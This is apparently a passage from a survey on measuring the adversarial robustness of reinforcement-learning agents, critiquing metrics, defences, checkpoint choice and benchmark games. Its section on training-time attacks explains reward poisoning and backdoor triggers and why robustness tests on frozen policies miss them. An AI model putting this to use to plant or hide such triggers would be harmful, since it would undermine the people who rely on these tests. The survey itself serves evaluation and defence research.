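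$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}\,R(0)} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} R(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

A value of 0.8 means the return averaged 80% of its clean level over the range of budgets. If the return fell in a straight line, it was only 60% of its clean level at the largest budget.

Very different curves can have the same area. Mohan and colleagues use budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. If straight lines join the results, a policy that keeps its full performance up to 0.025 and loses all of it at 0.05 scores 0.75. So does a policy that keeps about 74% at every budget above zero. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 would ruin the first policy but only moderately damage the second. The score also depends on the largest budget the researcher chooses, since stopping at 0.025 would give the first policy a perfect score.

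Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le q_\alpha\big]$$

where R is now the return of a single episode and q_α is the level that a share α of episodes fail to exceed. Suppose a landing agent scores 250 in nine episodes out of ten and crashes in the tenth for −150. Its average is 210, the same as that of an agent that scores 210 every time, but its CVaR at 10% is −150. CVaR takes many episodes to estimate, because the worst 5% of 120 episodes is only six. It also covers only bad luck under one particular attack, so it can't replace the search for a stronger attack.

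### When the clean return is near zero or negative

In each row below, the attack costs the agent 50 points.

| Clean return | Attacked return | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 10 | −40 | −400% |
| −100 | −150 | 150% |

The attack did the same damage each time, so it does not explain why the second agent appears to have failed catastrophically and the third appears to have improved.

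Even for a good agent, the fraction of the score retained depends on where the game sets zero. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and an agent that falls from 21 to 0 retains 0%. If the game added 21 points to every final score, the same play would take the agent from 42 to 21, and it would retain 50%. Subtracting the random policy's score from both scores before dividing removes this dependence, because the added points cancel.

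### Noise tests on the Atari Zoo

Such and colleagues tested whether some algorithms in the Atari Zoo learn more robust policies than others. They took 13 games and three runs of each algorithm, added increasingly strong normally distributed noise to the observations, and measured how far the scores fell. They plotted the results on two scales, both with zero set at the level of random play. The first scale divides an algorithm's score by its own noise-free score on that game, and the second divides it by the best score any of the algorithms reached on that game.

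On the first scale, scores declined less steeply for agents trained with policy-search algorithms (A2C, IMPALA and the two evolutionary methods), which adjust the policy directly, than for agents trained with value-based ones (DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X). But the value-based agents had higher absolute scores, and Such and colleagues acknowledge that this confounds the comparison. The comparison between agents A and B has the same structure.

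In Seaquest, Such and colleagues found that A2C and the two evolutionary methods tended to settle on the same mediocre behaviour, while Ape-X reached a different part of the game. A weak agent may tolerate noise because it repeats a simple routine that needs little information from the screen, so blurring the screen has little effect on its play. If so, the noise test partly measures how much of the screen an agent has learned to use.

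Such and colleagues dropped three of the 13 games from the own-score comparison because at least one algorithm had played worse than random there without noise. Suppose random play scores 200 and an agent scores 150 without noise and 190 with it. Its fraction is (190 − 200)/(150 − 200) = 0.2, so an agent that gained 40 points appears to have lost four-fifths of its skill. Dropping such games makes sense, but the rule keeps games in which an agent barely beats random play. If an agent scores 205 without noise in the same game, the divisor is 5, and a chance fluctuation of ten points in its noisy score changes its fraction by 2.

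A second experiment added noise to the weights instead of the observations. Such and colleagues perturbed only the convolutional layers, because every network in the zoo has the same ones. A2C and IMPALA held up better than the evolutionary methods, though Such and colleagues call the trend less than conclusive. They had thought the evolutionary methods might hold up best, since those methods train by perturbing weights. They again left three games out of the own-score plot.

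Neither experiment included an attacker, and random noise is a weak test of robustness, as Sun and colleagues' results on Road Runner showed.

### RoAd-RL's 192 configurations

In June 2026, Mohan and colleagues published a much larger grid of results with their RoAd-RL library. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents with the default settings of Stable-Baselines3. SAC, or soft actor-critic, is an algorithm for continuous actions such as engine thrust. The tasks were LunarLander, where the agent receives eight numbers about a descending spacecraft, and Highway, where it receives 25 numbers about the traffic.

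The experiments covered every combination of the six agents, four attack conditions (none, FGSM, PGD and the saliency attack JSMA) and eight defence conditions (none and seven filters), for a total of 192 configurations. Each configuration was run for 40 episodes with each of three seeds at each of five budgets. That is 600 episodes per configuration and 115,200 overall. The seeds vary only the evaluation, so each algorithm has one trained policy per task.

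The normalised areas for the undefended agents were:

| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

PGD damaged the LunarLander SAC agent far more than FGSM did, but it damaged the DQN agent less. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single gradient step is enough to push the DQN across a sensitive boundary between actions. But every FGSM perturbation is also within PGD's budget, so the PGD result for the DQN can't be close to the worst case.

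The SAC agents also faced a tighter limit, because the Euclidean norm of their perturbations was capped at epsilon. Moving all 25 Highway inputs by epsilon would produce a perturbation five times that limit. This makes the SAC agent's 0.590 on LunarLander more alarming and its perfect score on Highway less impressive.

### Agents that score 1 or more

The LunarLander PPO agent, the weak one mentioned under premise 4, has the highest areas in the table, at 1.28 to 1.47. Its best average over 200 training episodes was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. Mohan and colleagues describe it as operating near a random baseline, where small perturbations can act as helpful noise.

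"Near zero" probably describes this agent better than "near random", because random play on LunarLander scores far below zero. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust training algorithms, reports a random score of −213.9 for the continuous version of the task. Mohan and colleagues do not give the clean returns of the policies they evaluated, but their other results allow a rough estimate. With one filter, which clips unusual readings, the PPO agent had a normalised area of about −16.6. If that corresponds to an average return between −200 and −600, the clean return was only about 12 to 36 points.

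If the baseline was 20, an area of 1.471 means an average return of about 29, a gain of nine points in a game where a good agent scores over 250. Measured from a random score of −213.9, the 1.471 would become 1.04 and the filter's −16.6 would become −0.5, so the remarkable numbers would come mostly from dividing by 20.

The same correction raises the DQN's score under FGSM. If its clean return matched its best training average of 273.4, the attack lowered that return by about 57 points on average, which is 21% of the return but only 12% of its margin over random play.

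The Highway PPO agent is odder. It scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks and with every printed defence, including two that removed most of the Highway SAC agent's return. A policy that always takes the same action would produce this result, because changes to its observations can't affect its actions. Such a policy can even get a decent return if the traffic is easy enough, and this agent's best training average of 28.1 was higher than the DQN's 19.1. Counting how often the agent chose each action would show whether it always takes the same one. If it does ignore its observations, its robustness is real but doesn't show whether PPO policies that use their observations can withstand attack.

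### Defences that did more harm than the attacks

The next table adds the filters, all tested under PGD. Smoothing averages the last three observations, and the median filter takes the middle value of the last five. Squeezing rounds each reading to one of 16 levels, clipping limits readings that are far from recent ones, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted.

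| Agent | No defence | Smoothing | Median | Gaussian noise | Squeezing | Clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.847 | 0.804 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.426 | 1.884 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
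| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

PGD reduced the LunarLander DQN's return by 15%, and squeezing the attacked observations increased that drop to 57%. With clipping or the detector, the agent's average return was below zero. Mohan and colleagues suggest that rounding distorts a handful of sensor readings more than the attack does, and that squeezing may suit images better.

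The detector's results hardly depend on the attack. For the LunarLander DQN, the area was −2.018 under FGSM, −2.019 under PGD and −2.027 under JSMA. Attacks of different strength would not normally do such similar damage, so the detector must cause nearly all of it. If the detector flags ordinary changes in a fast descent as suspicious, the agent keeps acting on an old observation.

Results for each defence without an attack would confirm this directly, but the published table omits them. It contains 126 of the 192 configurations, leaving out all 48 without an attack and 18 that combine an attack with the seventh filter, which rescales and clips observations.

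Mohan and colleagues were right to divide every result by the undefended agent's clean result. With the detector, the Highway SAC agent scored 0.153, 0.170 and 0.166 under the three attacks. If it also scores about 0.16 with the detector and no attack, dividing by that score would have given results near 1, and the detector would have looked like a perfect defence despite ruining the agent's performance.

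### Is smoothing consistently strong?

The abstract of the RoAd-RL paper describes temporal smoothing as consistently strong. Across the 18 combinations of agent and attack in the paper's table, smoothing does better than no defence in six, worse in nine and the same in three. The three ties all involve the Highway PPO agent. Three of the nine losses involve the unreliable LunarLander PPO agent, but even without that agent, smoothing has as many losses as wins, with six of each.

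Five of the six gains from smoothing are small, ranging from 0.003 to 0.035. The largest gain is for the LunarLander SAC agent under PGD, where smoothing raises the area from 0.590 to 0.752. Mohan and colleagues call this a recovery of about 27%, because 0.752 is 27% higher than 0.590. But the attack had lowered the area by 0.410, and smoothing restored 0.162 of that, or about 40%.

Smoothing hurt the Highway SAC agent most. The agent scored about 1.00 under every attack without a defence and between 0.530 and 0.547 with smoothing, so the defence removed almost half the return of an agent that didn't need it. In the body of the paper, Mohan and colleagues make the narrower claim that smoothing is the most reliable defence on LunarLander. Their DQN and SAC results there support this claim, with smoothing winning in five of six cases.

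Smoothing also delays what the agent sees. If a car is at position x and moves v metres per step, the average of its last three positions is

$$\frac{(x - 2v) + (x - v) + x}{3} = x - v,$$

which is where it was one step ago. Delay may not be the whole explanation, however, because a five-step median lags by two steps and did about the same harm.

Even where smoothing wins, the attacks had no information about it. In RoAd-RL, an attack receives the current observation, the policy, and a small record with the budget, step number and random seed. It returns a perturbed observation, which the library passes through the defence. The attack has no access to the defence, so none of the built-in attacks is adaptive.

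An attacker that knew about the smoothing could exploit it. If the attack shifts one reading by +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05 on three successive steps, averaging reduces the shift to about 0.017, but if it shifts the reading by +0.05 on all three, the average shifts by the full 0.05. Users could test this by combining the filter and the policy into one object and passing that to the attack as the policy. They would have to keep the attack's trial calculations from altering the filter's memory of past observations. For squeezing they would also need a substitute gradient, since rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

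The lack of adaptive attacks weakens only the results that favour a defence. A defence that does more harm than an attack that ignores it has already failed, and an attacker who knew about the defence could only make the result worse.

### Benchmarks that standardise the disturbance

Two other projects standardise the tasks and disturbances but leave researchers to train the agents they test. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks, including robot control, tasks with safety limits and multi-agent tasks. Users can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. The disturbance can come from random noise, an adversary, a change to the robot's body or an outside event such as wind, and it can occur at every step or only occasionally. One adversary is a large language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward,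 and returns a false state for the agent to act on.

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is narrower, with six simulated robot tasks that have set ranges for physical quantities such as friction and body mass. An evaluation runs the frozen policy on a grid of settings within those ranges and reports its lowest and average scores. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both projects as young, with limited adoption.

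Zouitine and colleagues trained each method ten times for five million steps. TD3 is the ordinary algorithm, and the other three methods build on it. Domain randomisation varies the physics at random during training, M2TD3 trains against the least favourable physics, and RARL trains against an adversary that pushes the robot. The results for Hopper, a one-legged robot, are a real example of agents A and B. The last column is calculated from the other two.

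| Method | Average over the grid | Lowest on the grid | Lowest as a share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 733 | 69 | 9% |
| Domain randomisation | 1,688 | 245 | 15% |
| M2TD3 | 1,193 | 274 | 23% |
| RARL | 276 | 170 | 62% |

RARL has by far the best ratio, but domain randomisation scores higher even in its worst setting and six times as high on average. RARL's ratio is high mainly because its policies perform badly in every setting. Zouitine and colleagues note that robust algorithms can produce policies of little practical use. Whether M2TD3 or domain randomisation is better on Hopper depends on whether the user cares more about the lowest score or the average.

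Zouitine and colleagues don't use this ratio. A retained fraction would fail on some of their tasks, because TD3's lowest score is −124 on the four-legged Ant and −546 on HalfCheetah. Their scale puts TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1:

$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}|}$$

This handles negative returns, but it becomes unstable when TD3 and M2TD3 score about the same. On the humanoid stand-up task, their lowest scores are 64,577 and 71,901, a gap of 7,324. M2TD3's standard deviation between runs there is 24,317, which becomes 3.32 on this scale. On the two-legged Walker, the standard deviation is larger relative to M2TD3's score (60%, against 34% for the humanoid), but it becomes only 0.63 because TD3 scores far below M2TD3.

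The same small gap distorts averages across tasks. A fifth method, which trains against disturbed actions, scores between −0.04 and −0.31 on four tasks and −2.22 on the humanoid. Its average over the five tasks is −0.58, and about three-quarters of that comes from the humanoid.

### Fixed reference points

Chen and colleagues give each task a fixed lower and upper reference return, shared by all methods, and score a policy from 0 to 100 by where its return falls between them. For a car-racing game, the lower reference is −30.4, the random policy's return, and the upper is 900, the return at which the game counts as solved. Because they don't divide each agent's return by its own clean return, a weak policy gets a low score whether or not a disturbance affects it.

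Chen and colleagues trained 14 robust and six standard algorithms with five seeds each, froze the policies and tested them on 220 disturbances. The robust algorithms averaged 10.3 points more than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points more under the strongest. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust training helps at every level. But the lead narrowed because the robust group lost 5.2 points more than the standard group as the disturbances grew. Robust training produced better policies under disturbance, but these results don't show that its policies degrade more slowly.

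A return can also omit harm. In a simulated drawer-opening task, Chen and colleagues found that two methods were equally robust by success rate, both succeeding 99.6% of the time when the physics differed from training. But one stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, and the other in none.

### Reporting quality and robustness separately

A study of a defence needs at least four raw returns, because the defence and the attack can each be on or off. Suppose they are:

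| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,000 | 400 |
| Defence | 700 | 650 |

The defended agent's return under attack is 93% of its own clean return but only 65% of the undefended agent's clean return. The four returns, unlike these two percentages, also show when the defence is worth using. It lowers the return by 300 points without an attack and raises it by 250 under one, so it increases the average return only if attacks occur in more than about 55% of episodes.

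If a paper also gives the return at each budget and the score of random play on the same version of the game, readers can calculate whichever fraction or area they prefer. Papers should also report the spread across training runs and a tail measure such as CVaR. RoAd-RL can compute CVaR, but Mohan and colleagues report only areas.

Researchers can test whether a policy depends on its observations by replacing them with observations recorded in an unrelated episode. If the return barely changes, an attack on the observations can't reveal much about the policy's robustness.

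Comparing algorithms also requires agents of similar quality. Such and colleagues planned to repeat their noise test with the Atari Zoo's human-level checkpoints, so that the agents would start from roughly similar scores. DQN and Rainbow have no human-level checkpoints, so Ape-X would be the only value-based algorithm in the test. Researchers could still match a finished DQN agent with an earlier A2C checkpoint that has the same score on that game.

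## Testing only fully trained policies

If a researcher matches a finished DQN agent with an earlier A2C checkpoint, the attack on A2C targets a policy that nobody meant to use. Most attack studies test only finished policies. Huang and colleagues, for example, describe theirs as "fully trained". This relies on premise 5, that the end of training is the stage that matters. But researchers use at least four rules to decide when training has ended. Some stop after a fixed number of frames, some when the learning curve goes flat, and some when the agent reaches a target score. Others keep the checkpoint with the best score.

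### Four rules and four victims

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* includes results that let us compare these rules on one training run. The paper introduced ATLA, the defence that alternates between training an attacker and training the policy. For four simulated robots, it reports the agent's average return at five points in training, both without an attack and under Robust Sarsa, the attack that trains a new critic for the victim. Each cell below shows the clean return, then the attacked return.

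| Robot | 20% of training | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,440 / 716 | 1,161 / 631 | 3,013 / 1,089 | 3,569 / 3,181 | 3,291 / 2,244 |
| Walker | 989 / 882 | 3,506 / 1,744 | 2,203 / 739 | 3,803 / 2,550 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 2,634 / 216 | 4,532 / 1,903 | 5,007 / 3,040 | 5,127 / 3,040 | 5,393 / 4,136 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,525 / 3,986 | 5,567 / 3,986 | 5,955 / 4,911 | 5,956 / 4,571 | 6,300 / 4,806 |

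On Hopper, plausible versions of the four rules pick four different policies.

| Rule | Checkpoint | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on reaching 3,000 points | 20% | 21% |
| Stop after two million steps | 40% | 54% |
| Keep the highest clean return | 80% | 89% |
| Stop when the clean return changes by less than 10% | 100% | 68% |

In the same paper, the undefended PPO agent for Hopper trained for two million steps and ATLA trained for five million. A researcher who wanted to compare them at equal experience would therefore test ATLA 40% of the way through its training, when it is at its worst. ATLA might have done better at that point if the run had been planned to end there, for instance with a different learning-rate schedule.

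Victim policies trained for the same number of frames can also be much closer to fully trained in some games than in others. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN agents on four Atari games, with five runs of each. After 50 million frames, the agents had reached 98% of their 100-million-frame score in Freeway but only 65% in Hero.

A flat learning curve does not guarantee a good policy, because training can stall. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* proves, under some assumptions, that robust training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, but the policy at that point may not be the best one. On HalfCheetah, policies from ordinary training averaged 5,048 points without an attack and −213 under the strongest of six attacks. Policies from robust training averaged 1,412 without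 an attack and 1,079 under the strongest. A researcher could call both kinds of policy converged, even though they differ greatly in quality and robustness.

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agents were the checkpoints with the best validation scores, and training for pole balancing stopped at the first perfect average of 200 points. Stopping there saves time, but an agent that has just learned to balance perfectly may still be close to choosing a wrong action in many states. More training might have widened that margin.

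Choosing the checkpoint with the best average score introduces a bias when scores are noisy. Sun and colleagues attacked a Seaquest DQN whose score had a standard deviation of 2,716 between episodes. If ten checkpoints with that much noise were equally good and each played ten episodes, the best average would overstate their true return by about 1,300 points. A researcher who used this average as the clean return would overstate the damage from an attack. Playing fresh episodes with the chosen checkpoint removes the bias.

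### Keeping only the best runs

Researchers also choose among training runs. For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. For A3C on Seaquest, only one policy qualified.

Leaving out weak policies was reasonable because the attack relies on the victim's preferred action being sensible. But the rule can hide how robustness varies with score. Suppose five runs score 1,000, 900, 850, 500 and 300 without an attack, and keep 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90% of those scores when attacked. The three that qualify keep 30% on average, while all five keep 50%. If the weak runs had been the more fragile ones, the rule would have made the algorithm look more robust than it is.

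The rule also hides how reliably the recipe works. A recipe that succeeds once in five attempts and one that always succeeds can both produce a strong victim for the results. Because the threshold is relative to the maximum, a single qualifying policy could mean that the other four runs failed, or that they did reasonably well and one did exceptionally well. On Seaquest, only one A3C policy met the threshold, so the transfer tests had no second one to use as a same-algorithm substitute.

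Keeping only the best of five trained agents has a similar effect on certificates. The policy-smoothing study did this for Freeway at each noise level. The chosen policy's certificate is still valid, but someone who trains a single new agent with the same recipe should expect a lower one.

The ATLA study chose its agents more carefully. It trained 21 agents with each setup, ranked them by their lowest return under four attacks, and selected the median agent. It then tested only that agent against the learned attackers, which take more compute. This method doesn't show the spread between the 21 runs, but it avoids reporting the luckiest one.

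### Robustness at successive checkpoints

If a late checkpoint loses more points under attack than an early one, this may be because it had a higher score to begin with, rather than because of its stage of training. The human-level checkpoints that Such and colleagues released help separate these two explanations.

The Hopper run happens to include two checkpoints with similar clean returns, 3,440 at 20% of training and 3,569 at 80%. Under attack, the earlier checkpoint scored 716 and the later one 3,181. The small difference in clean return can't explain a gap that large, which is the best evidence here against judging robustness by whether clean return has leveled off.

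However, this is one agent that trained with a defence, and the attack was not the strongest available. A learned attacker reduced the finished Hopper agent's score to 1,772 points, compared with 2,244 under Robust Sarsa. Some results may also contain copying errors, because Ant has the same attacked average and standard deviation, 3,040 ± 241, at 60% and 80% of training, and HalfCheetah repeats 3,986 ± 564 at 20% and 40%.

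The ATLA paper reports that training undefended PPO for longer may slightly raise its clean return but does not affect its return under strong attacks. If that holds more widely, choosing a late checkpoint matters mainly for defended policies, which are still learning to resist attacks after they have learned the task.

Two agents matched by score, for example at human level, may have had very different amounts of experience, and one may be near its limit while the other is still improving quickly. To separate the effects of algorithm and training stage, researchers need at least two comparisons, one at equal scores and one at equal experience. If the same algorithm is more robust in both, neither score nor experience alone can explain why it is more robust.

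Few studies plot return under attack over the course of training. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), the conference paper on CAR-DQN, does so for four Atari games, with and without PGD, a repeated-gradient attack. CAR-DQN's two curves stayed close together in every game, while the performance of WocaR, a rival defence, tended to decline in Bank Heist. The paper attributes such declines to robustness objectives that conflict with the ordinary training loss. A researcher who kept the best checkpoint would presumably rate WocaR higher in that game than one who kept the last. PGD doesn't plan ahead, so these curves could miss weaknesses that a learned attacker would find.

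Other studies track how policies handle changes that no attacker chose. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) found that training PPO with disturbances to the physics slightly improved its handling of large disturbances later. The gains shrank when training continued for another 500,000 or one million steps.

Farebrother and colleagues tested their DQN agents every 500,000 frames on other modes of the same games. Agents trained on Freeway's default mode kept improving there, but their scores on two modes with faster and heavier traffic rose and then fell. By 50 million frames, they averaged 31.4 points on the default mode and at most 0.2 on the other two. Adding standard measures against overfitting raised those two scores to 5.8 and 4.4, and performance on both modes then improved through most of training. The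 late decline in Freeway therefore depends on the training recipe and doesn't necessarily follow from long training. The other games didn't clearly show the same decline.

These curves are probably rare partly because they take so much compute. The ATLA study typically trained 100 to 200 learned attackers against each finished agent, so doing the same at five checkpoints would take 500 to 1,000. An attack that needs less compute makes the curve practical, but an apparent rise in robustness may then mean only that the attack became less effective.

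### Starting from another agent's position

As a policy improves, it tends to follow its own successful routines, so a test that always begins at the normal start covers a small part of the game. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of state:

- on-policy states, which the agent encounters when it follows its own policy;
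- off-policy states, which some other policy could reach from the normal start;
- unreachable states, which are valid positions that no policy can reach from the normal start.

They tested a DQN variant on Amidar, a game where the player scores by walking along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. To create off-policy states, they let a human or another agent play first, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. To create unreachable states, they rebuilt the game so that they could move the player or fill in part of the grid before play began.

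In one example, filling in a single line segment, which left less of the level to complete, cut the agent's score to about a tenth of normal. When the player started in a different place, or a few segments were already filled, the agent often stood still and lost without completing a segment. Agents trained on these starts scored 90% and 77% as much as the original agent did on the normal game, so the starts were not too hard in themselves. Nobody had searched for the most harmful changes, either.

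In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) ran a larger test with ten agents per algorithm on each of four robots. They had each agent play 200 episodes and sampled five positions from each of its 100 best. A different agent then took over from each position and had to keep the robot from falling. The original agents almost never failed from these positions, so the positions were recoverable. The table gives the failure rates when both agents were trained with the same algorithm, with the original agent's rate first. The robust versions of PPO are SA-PPO on Humanoid and ATLA on the other three robots.

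| Robot | SAC | PPO | Robust PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% → 38.0% | 3.9% → 81.6% | 0.1% → 77.0% |
| Walker | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.0% → 70.1% | 0.6% → 76.2% |
| Hopper | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.9% → 56.5% | 0.0% → 39.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.0% → 3.5% | 1.3% → 3.8% |

Each humanoid agent normally kept its balance by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent that took over from another had to change the posture without falling. Ant was much easier because it has four legs.

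The PPO and robust PPO columns involve different starting positions, so their failure rates aren't directly comparable. From positions left by ordinary PPO agents, robust PPO failed less often than ordinary PPO on Humanoid (63.2% against 81.6%) and Hopper (36.8% against 56.5%), but slightly more often on Walker (75.1% against 70.1%). Failures remained common even where robust training helped. Lan and colleagues stress that their test measures something different from resistance to small perturbations. The two may still interact during an attack, because a single wrong action can put the victim in an unfamiliar position, where it may fail without further interference. The victim's return under attack therefore depends on both how easily the attacker can change its action and how well it recovers.

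Failing to recover from a position that another agent reached matters more for a car that takes over from a human driver, the example Lan and colleagues give, than for a robot that always runs alone from a fixed start. An agent's value estimates may also give warning of failure. When SAC took over from another SAC agent on Humanoid, its estimates averaged about 590 on familiar states, 305 on unfamiliar states where it succeeded and 103 on unfamiliar states where it failed. But this warning isn't reliable for every algorithm, since the Amidar agents' estimates were consistently too high in off-policy and unreachable states.

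These failures are a weaker argument against testing late in training than they first appear, because how varied the training was seems to matter more than when it stopped. Witty and colleagues also saved their agent after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions, before its training score levelled off at about 50 million, and the earlier versions handled the changed games only slightly better. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled the score on human starts and unreachable states. Lan and colleagues reset SAC agents to positions from the agents' own past during training, and in most settings failures fell by more than two-thirds with no loss of ordinary performance.

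### Attacks that happen during training

A test on a frozen policy starts after training ends, so it can't measure how easily someone could have corrupted that training. One such attack is reward poisoning, in which the attacker changes the rewards the agent learns from. Gu and colleagues test changes to the reward both during and after training, but the reward has no direct effect on a policy during evaluation, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* explains.

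A poisoned policy can do very well on a robustness test. The robot at the junction earns 10 points by crossing the bridge on the left and 6 by going right. During training, an attacker adds 5 points to the reward for going right, which raises it to 11, so the robot learns to go right. If an observation attack is too weak to change that choice, the frozen robot scores 6 with or without the attack. Its retained fraction is 100%, although the poisoning has lowered its score by 4 points in every episode.

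In this case, anyone who knew what a good robot scores would notice the low clean return. An implanted trigger, or backdoor, is harder to detect. The attacker tampers with training so that the policy performs well until a chosen pattern appears in its observations. *TrojDRL*, which Li and colleagues cite, evaluates such attacks on deep reinforcement learning.

Suppose the trigger is a white square of three by three pixels on a black part of the screen. Clean episodes never contain it, and an attack that can change each pixel by only one grey level can't produce it. Under the L1 norm, the budget that Huang and colleagues call 0.001 would be large enough, because it allows a total change of about 28 units and drawing the square in one frame requires nine. But the attack would have to find those nine pixels among 28,224 inputs, and the gradient may not point to them.

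One reply is that people who download a policy only need to know what its weights do, not how it was trained. That deals with the robot's poisoned reward, but the test can still miss a trigger that is already in the weights. To support a claim that a training recipe is secure, researchers must instead corrupt the training and then examine the policies it produces.

Agents that keep learning can do better or worse than a frozen copy would. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) attacked DQN agents during training on Breakout and Pong, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004. When the attack hit 20% or 40% of steps, the agents' scores dropped and then recovered. At 80% or 100%, they did not recover before the experiments ended. A frozen policy could not have recovered, so testing one would overstate the lasting damage from occasional attacks.

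The same study compared two exploration methods. Agents that sometimes took random actions lost less performance under the lighter attacks, while agents with noise in their network weights recovered in fewer training iterations. A test on a frozen policy can measure the loss in performance but not how quickly the agent recovers with further training.

In-context agents receive a record of their recent actions and rewards as input, so they can adapt even though their weights are frozen. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains attackers to corrupt those rewards, and trains an agent alongside them as a defence. Because false rewards affect these agents' behaviour even after training, a test that changes only their other observations leaves out one kind of attack.

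### The case for final policies

Users run finished policies, so attacks on those policies measure the risk users face. A vulnerability that disappears before training ends doesn't affect them. Early checkpoints can also produce misleadingly good results, because a poor agent has little return to lose. At 20% of training, the Walker agent in the ATLA study retained 89% of its clean return under attack, more than the 84% it retained at the end. But its return under attack was only 882, compared with 3,239 for the finished agent.

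The case for testing only the fully trained policy is strong when a claim concerns one deployed policy, and an earlier checkpoint adds little. Earlier checkpoints matter more for a claim about a defence, because other people will train their own policies and stop at slightly different times. Between 80% and 100% of training, the Hopper agent's clean return fell by 278 points and its return under attack fell by 937. With 50 episodes per result, the larger drop is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise between episodes. Attacking the last two or three checkpoints takes much less compute than following a whole run, and would show whether a reported result depends on exactly when training stopped.

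## Testing on a handful of games

Attacking the last few checkpoints of a run can show that a result doesn't depend on exactly when training stopped, but all those checkpoints play the same game. To claim that a defence protects Atari agents, or DQN agents in general, a researcher also needs premise 6, that the tested games represent the tasks in the claim. The standard Atari benchmark has 57 games, and the studies below used at most nine of them.

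| Year | Study | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Huang and colleagues | Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders |
| 2017 | *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* | Pong |
| 2017 | *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* | Breakout, Pong |
| 2020 | Zhang and colleagues | Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist, Road Runner |
| 2020 | Oikarinen and colleagues | Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist, Road Runner |
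| 2021 | The paper that introduced PA-AD | Alien, Boxing, Breakout, Freeway, Pong, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham; Bank Heist for defended agents |
| 2021 | Tekgul and colleagues | Breakout, Freeway, Pong |
| 2022 | Liang and colleagues | Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist, Road Runner |
| 2024 | Fujimoto and colleagues | Asteroids, Beam Rider, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Q*bert, Road Runner, Seaquest, Space Invaders |
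| 2025 | Li and colleagues | Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist, Road Runner |
| 2026 | Mohan and colleagues | None (lunar landing and highway driving) |

Pong appears in all ten Atari studies, Freeway and Road Runner in six each, and Bank Heist in five. Four of the defence papers use the same four games. These studies are not a random sample of the field, and some share authors or code, but they show how the games used in one paper become the default for the next.

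### Why the same games keep returning

Researchers mostly justify their choice of games by citing precedent. Liang and colleagues say they followed "most prior works" and the released code, and Li and colleagues say they followed Zhang, Oikarinen, Liang and their colleagues. Using the same games lets readers compare new results with older tables, and lets researchers download the agents they compare against. Li and colleagues used the released SA-DQN and RADIAL agents and retrained only WocaR, whose official code wraps the games differently. If they had added a fifth game, they would have had to train all the competing agents themselves, and readers would have had to trust that they did it well.

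Training time is another reason to test on only a few games. On one graphics card, Li and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train a RADIAL agent, 14 for their own CAR-DQN, 20 for WocaR and 27 for SA-DQN. Training all four once takes about 73 hours per game, or about 12 days for four games and 173 days for the full benchmark of 57. Five runs of each on the full benchmark would take more than two years, not counting the time to train learned attackers.

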